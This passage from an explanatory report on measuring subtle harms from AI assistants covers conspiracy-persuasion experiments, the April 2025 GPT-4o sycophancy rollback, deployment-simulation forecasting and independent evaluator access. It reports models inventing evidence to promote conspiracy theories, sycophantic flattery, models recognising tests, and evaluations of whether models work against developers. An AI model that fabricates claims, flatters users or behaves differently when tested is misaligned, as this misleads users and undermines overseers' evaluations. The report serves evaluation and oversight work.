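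Multiplying each group's error rate by its share of all articles gives an estimate of how many faulty articles it contributed. Wholly AI-generated articles made up 5.2% of the total, so about 2.1% of all articles were AI-generated and contained such an error. Human-written articles made up 90.9%, so about 4.5% of all articles were human-written and contained one. Most of the faulty articles would therefore be human-written, even though an AI-generated article was eight times as likely to be faulty. With only 100 articles in each group, the human error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and nobody checked the articles of mixed authorship. Still, readers can learn little about harm from figures such as "9% of news is AI-written" and "41% of AI news contains errors" without multiplying them and comparing the result with what people produce unaided.

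### Private beliefs and public posts

A false belief that someone acquires from a chatbot spreads only if they repeat it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both steps in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, randomly assigned each one to a model that argued either for or against the theory, and asked for the rating again afterwards.

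The researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards for the first experiment and used the standard version for the second. In both, they told the model it could invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version to make only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they compared four newer models with their normal safeguards and again told the models they could invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
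|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, with or without its safeguards. Large changes were more common when it argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Yet people rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. This is another reason not to treat people's approval of an assistant as evidence that it benefits them.

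GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and declined to argue for it in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points. In these conversations, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini.

The instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's harmful effect by about three-fifths and barely changed its ability to refute theories. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model, limited to accurate facts, did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. In the other conversations, the harmful effect was still 64% as large as before, apparently because the model could mislead people with true statements. The researchers had not registered this third experiment separately, and they treat its results as exploratory. They also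 don't expect such an instruction to stop someone determined to misuse a model.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory talked to another copy of the model, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. But this correction was immediate and covered exactly what the person had just heard, and hardly anyone gets a correction like that outside an experiment.

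In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello and colleagues used five language models to classify which side each post took, and counted a post as shared if its writer rated the likelihood above 50 out of 100.

After people talked with a model told to argue against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the model was told to argue for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and each increase could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed what people would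 post about three times as much as arguing for it. The paper gives a ratio of 28 for all conversations, but GPT-5.2's refusals account for much of that figure.

The likely reason is that people are more careful in public than in private, since posting something false can damage their reputation. But people may also become less keen to post a conspiracy theory the second time they are asked, which would make refutation look stronger and promotion look weaker. A drop of about 8 points from this cause would make the two effects on favourable posts roughly equal. The experiment can't exclude such a drop because it had no group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues left this group out because earlier studies had found that belief doesn't change without a relevant conversation, but those studies don't cover posts.

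The posts were also imaginary, and the people had chosen theories they were unsure about. Even so, the result is encouraging for public debate, because conversations with Claude and Grok barely changed what people would post. But those conversations raised private belief by more than 20 points, so a team that monitored only social media would have missed most of the effect.

### How far posts travel

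Few posts reach many people, which makes average reach misleading. Suppose users publish 10,000 slanted drafts, and 9,990 get 10 readers each while the other 10 get 100,000 each. Those ten posts account for 91% of all reads, but a random sample of 500 posts would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Researchers with access to view counts should therefore sample by views, as Pinterest does.

The best evidence on reach comes from X, where users can publicly ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The case is unusual because everyone can see that a model wrote the answer. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a study that counted 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and the chatbot Perplexity between February and September 2025. An analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok found that its answers often reach only small audiences. Counting fact-checks would therefore greatly overstate how many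 people they inform or mislead.

The quality of Grok's verdicts is hard to judge. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. Grok may have been about as good as the fact-checkers, or it may have been wrong on different posts.

Chatbot fact-checks mostly cover posts that would otherwise get no correction. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts on which users had called Grok overlapped with Community Notes, X's system for volunteer corrections. A mistake by Grok is therefore unlikely to have a volunteer's note beside it. Some users pass on Grok's verdict to correct someone else. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 such corrections with 50 that people wrote themselves, but it includes only corrections that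 received a reply, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

### Demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits misinformation far more than supply does, so more AI text doesn't mean that people read more misinformation. False stories were already free and abundant before generative AI, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active users read most of them, and sought them out because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. People's attention is also limited, so an extra million false articles would mostly go unread. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

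Events have so far supported those who doubted that AI-written content would have large effects. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the 2024 elections, concludes that the large effects many people predicted did not occur. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) takes the threat of AI propaganda more seriously, but agrees that restricting supply is only a partial solution while demand stays the same.

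The data on where AI text appears also suggest that it makes up less of what people read than of what exists. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many important sites link to them, which is only a rough guide to readership. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Similarly, if large newspapers account for 80% of all newspaper reading, about 3% of the newspaper articles people read are AI-assisted, compared with 9% of those published.

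This argument is convincing for propaganda and invented news, which have to compete for attention, but much weaker for harms that are hard to see. The letter about the school merger doesn't have to compete, because the local paper's readers would have read whatever the parent sent. A press release or a complaint also has a ready audience. In these cases AI changes the content of something people were going to read anyway. The person with the parking fine also isn't looking for misinformation.

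Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set accidental errors aside. They saw no clear way for well-meaning users' mistakes to spread widely, and they expected publishers to keep such errors out of the news. The error rate that Russell and colleagues found in AI-generated articles suggests that many small papers are not doing so. Simon, Altay and Mercier also rely mainly on evidence from rich democracies, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

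### Loss of variety

If thousands of people use the same few assistants, their writing may become more alike even when every text is accurate. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled studies of this. In one, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. In another, Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays that people wrote with a model. Using assistants from different companies may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that their styles also converge.

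No reviewer could find this harm by reading texts one at a time. A common way to measure it is to turn each text into an embedding and calculate the average similarity between all pairs. Suppose two AI-assisted letters have a similarity of 0.8 and any other pair has 0.5. If a share α of the letters is AI-assisted, the average is

$$0.5 + 0.3\,\alpha^2$$

If 20% of letters are AI-assisted, the average rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, because 4% of pairs consist of two AI-assisted letters. If 80% are, it reaches 0.69. A newspaper that checked for lost variety today might find almost none and still see a steep loss later. Comparing AI-assisted letters with one another would reveal the problem sooner.

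The controlled studies are good evidence that assistants reduce variety within a task, but weaker evidence about public debate, where people also choose what to write about. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts, in a study the CHI paper also describes, and found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. This is a smaller loss than if people had started making the same arguments.

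### AI text that returns as a source

Chatbots can cite published AI text as evidence in their answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the pages the chatbots cited. Pangram classified about 16% of these sources as AI-generated. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a much higher share for ChatGPT alone, with 38.9% of references in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

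The two studies used different questions, so the difference between 16% and 43% isn't evidence that the problem grew. Within *RAG Collapse*, the June figure was 27.5% for one type of prompt and 45.8% for the other. The rise from January to June is better evidence, since it appeared for both types.

The two figures also don't show that chatbots prefer AI-written pages. The 24% for the whole web is the wrong comparison, because a question about a new phone and a question about a tax rule lead to very different pages. A fair test would take all the pages a search returns for a question and compare the AI-written share of the pages the chatbot cites with the share of those it doesn't.

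An AI-generated source may be accurate, but a mistake can look better supported each time someone publishes it. Suppose a model wrongly tells a resident that the deadline for contesting a parking fine is 28 days, and three small websites publish AI-written guides with the same error. A chatbot or automated fact-checker that searches the web will then find three sources for the wrong deadline. Counting sources works only if they are independent. When an error would be harmful, a checker should look for the earliest page that makes the claim and compare it with the original authority, in this case the council's rules.

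## Comparing model versions and deciding when to act

Providers measure harm mainly to make decisions, such as whether to release a new version of a model or withdraw the current one. Suppose an assistant's measured rate of harmful agreement rises from 0.08% of conversations to 0.10% after an update. The cause may be the update, or it may be a change in the assistant's users, the topics they ask about, or the detector.

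### Separating the possible causes

| Method | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send both versions the same prompts | Differences in users and topics | How users react to each version |
| Randomly assign users to a version | Differences in users, topics and dates | Harms that take longer than the test |
| Reweight the results by topic | Changes in the mix of topics | Changes in who asks about each topic |
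| Relabel old conversations with the current judge | Changes in the judge | Changes in users and topics |

Random assignment gives the clearest answer, but it requires running both versions at once. If the provider has already moved everyone to the new version, it can apply the new rate for each topic to the old mix of topics:

$$\theta_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_k w_k^{\text{old}}\,\theta_k^{\text{new}}$$

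Here *w* is a topic's share of conversations and θ is the rate of harm within it. Suppose the rate is 0.44% in personal conversations and 0.04% in all others, under both versions. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 15% of the total, the overall rate rises from 0.08% to 0.10% even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. The adjusted rate stays at 0.08%. The provider should publish both figures, because users are encountering more harm even if the update didn't cause it.

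Reweighting can't correct for changes within a topic. For example, disempowerment potential in rated Claude conversations also rose within the highest-risk topics, where users or their willingness to give feedback may have changed.

A change in the judge can produce the same rise. If its false positive rate goes from 0.05% to 0.07%, the measured rate rises by 0.02 percentage points with no change in the assistant. Evaluators can detect this by keeping a sample of old conversations and running the current judge on it. If the old sample's rate also rises from 0.08% to 0.10%, the difference comes from the judge. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores on one set of safety tests before comparing them with later models' scores, because the graders had changed.

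Even an unchanged judge can make more mistakes on a new assistant that writes differently, so people need to label some conversations from each version. Privacy rules may require the provider to delete old conversations, in which case it can relabel public ones instead.

Rates also fluctuate while a single version is in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the typical variation within one OpenAI release was larger than the typical difference between consecutive releases. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions after launch. Whatever the cause, an analyst who compares the week before an update with the week after could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the update.

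### How many conversations a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

conversations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 0.08% to 0.10%, *n* is about 352,000. A team that compared only 50,000 conversations per version would miss this rise about 82% of the time. Detecting a doubling to 0.16% takes only about 29,000.

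These figures assume a perfect detector. If the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the team needs about 747,000 conversations per version, because missed cases shrink the measured difference and false positives add noise.

Harmful conversations also cluster among certain users. If each user contributes *m* conversations and ρ is the correlation between conversations by the same user, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so even with a perfect detector, the comparison would require about 690,000 conversations.

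Testing many harms at once raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that tests 20 independent categories at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if nothing has changed. The team should therefore name its main categories in advance or use a stricter significance level for each test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large randomised comparison is no help if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

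The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests before launch were generally good. So were the results of its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it decided to launch the model based on the results.

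By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

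- adding sycophancy tests to the checks before each launch
- treating problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good
- giving more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes letting volunteers try a version early
- announcing even subtle updates and describing their known limitations

The A/B tests probably measured approval correctly, but approval was a poor guide, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

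OpenAI's longer account gives no sycophancy rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. This episode was also unusually easy to notice. Willison writes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about it. An update that raised harmful agreement from 0.08% to 0.10% would probably have passed the same tests without drawing complaints.

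### Testing before release

A provider can look for harms that build up over several messages by having one language model play a user and another reply. The simulated user might believe that their manager is pushing them out and get annoyed when the assistant disagrees. Each reply affects the next message, so the test can reveal agreement that escalates over the conversation. But like other scripted tests, it can't show how often real users encounter the problem, and a simulated user may not argue as a person would.

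Replaying real conversations gives a better estimate of frequency. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, call their method deployment simulation.

1. They draw random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep the conversation up to that point.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A judge with fixed instructions labels the replies, which gives a forecast rate for each known category.
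5. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

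The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted 7. The replayed conversations were also realistic. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the replayed and the real conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

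The forecasts of actual rates were less successful. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They did particularly badly on four categories that resemble low-visibility harms.

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
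| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

In all four categories, GPT-5.2's rate was closer to the measured rate than the forecast was. The forecast for emotional reliance was a slight fall, but the measured rate more than doubled, so the replay would have falsely reassured OpenAI.

Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay system and the real product, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. The fix may improve later forecasts, but the method, like the replay in *DelusionEval*, can't show how users would respond to the new model.

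An audit of replayed conversations can also miss rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues calculate that a new behaviour would need to occur in roughly 0.003% of responses for a sample of about 700,000 to be reasonably sure to include at least ten examples. They assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears ten times, which is optimistic for a subtle harm.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, but the range that covered 95% of predictions was a factor of 11, so a forecast of 0.08% could mean a real rate anywhere from about 0.007% to 0.9%. Errors were much larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which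 WildChat rarely contains. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying public conversations is therefore useful for finding problems but not accurate enough to decide between two similar versions.

Anthropic's open tool Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared its ranking of 11 models with a ranking based on WildChat, and the two agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. They suggest that both methods may mainly reflect common faults, such as hallucination and poorly judged refusals. They also got nearly the same ranking when they replaced their OpenAI judge with another OpenAI model, but this doesn't rule out a bias shared by OpenAI's models. Agreement between two tests is also weaker evidence than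 a comparison with rates after release.

### Turning a rate into a decision

A provider has to decide how serious a harm is before it can decide whether a rate is acceptable. Suppose the old version has mild cases in 1% of conversations and severe ones in 0.08%, while the new version has 0.8% and 0.10%. The new version is better only if a severe case counts less than ten times as much as a mild one. Publishing this break-even weight lets readers apply their own judgement, and a separate limit on severe cases prevents a provider from offsetting an increase in them with a decrease in mild ones.

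The provider should set two alarm levels before it sees the results. Crossing the lower level could require staff to read flagged conversations and relabel an old sample. Crossing the higher level could require them to pause the rollout or restore the previous version. Even a single case of some harms, such as an assistant encouraging suicide, should trigger a review.

People will soon ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Testing one category every day at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring the rate to be three standard errors above normal would reduce this to about one every two years if chance were the only source of variation. Because real rates also fluctuate from week to week, the provider should also base the limits on how much the rate has varied in the past.

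Before releasing a new version, the provider should decide on the largest increase it would accept and check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Finding no significant increase isn't enough, since a small test would rarely detect one. Suppose the limit is 0.02 percentage points, and a test with 352,000 conversations per version finds rates of 0.080% for the old version and 0.085% for the new one. Ignoring detector errors, the interval for the change runs from −0.008 to 0.018 points, so the new version passes. If the interval had reached 0.03 points, the provider would need more data before releasing it.

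It makes sense to require less evidence to withdraw an update than to release one. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas leaving a harmful version in place could have affected hundreds of millions of people.

A fix also needs testing for side effects. An assistant can become less sycophantic by disagreeing with everyone, so the test has to include users who are right.

| Version | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
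|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 60% | 95% |
| Fix A | 20% | 93% |
| Fix B | 20% | 55% |

The two fixes would score equally well on a test with only mistaken users, even though Fix B is needlessly contrary. To catch evasiveness, the team can also count refusals, answers that take no position and correct claims per response. It should repeat the crisis tests too, because Qwen3.5-9B responded poorly to users at risk despite its low sycophancy.

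### Manipulation thresholds at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Companies also set thresholds for model capabilities. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes an exploratory "critical capability level" that Google DeepMind has added to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. This level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company bases its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation experiments.

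King's description gives no numerical cutoff, and she warns that laboratory behaviour doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The threshold concerns what malicious users could do with a model. An assistant could stay well below that threshold and still agree with thousands of mistaken users a day, so a provider needs a separate limit for harm in ordinary use.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must decide whether each risk is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and repeat the process until it is. ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, adds in *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that providers must write scenarios of how each risk could arise. The law firm BCLP notes that providers must also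 send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

The code is voluntary, though it offers a way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting. Providers must also report serious incidents, and they have two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A slanted summary or a wrong deadline given by a model will rarely cause such an incident. The code could still cover widespread subtle harm if a provider identifies it as a systemic risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but that depends largely on the provider's own assessment.

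### What outside evaluators can see

Most outside researchers can test public models and replay public conversations, but can't read a provider's logs. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can't block METR's publications but can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Accenture, another evaluator, is less independent because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan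 to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under restricted rules, but allowed to explain the limits of its work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls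 short of Altman's promise, which is a fair reading of the published terms.

Transluce's work is the most relevant to low-visibility harms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

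ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines the four assignments, which mostly concern whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. None of the assignments is to estimate how often ordinary users receive false, slanted or sycophantic answers.

### What a credible public report must state

- The harm's definition, with exceptions and borderline examples, and whether the rate covers potential or actualised harm
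- The population, dates, exclusions and unit of counting
- The detector's version, its recall and false positive rate on similar traffic, and how many human labels support them
- The raw and corrected rates, with confidence intervals
- For a comparison, how users came to have each version, whether the topics changed, whether the same judge labelled both, and the smallest change the test could detect
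- The severity weights and alarm levels, when the provider set them, and what it did when a rate crossed one
- Any side effects of a fix, including refusals and needless disagreement
- Who checked the results independently, what they could not see, and who could edit or block their findings
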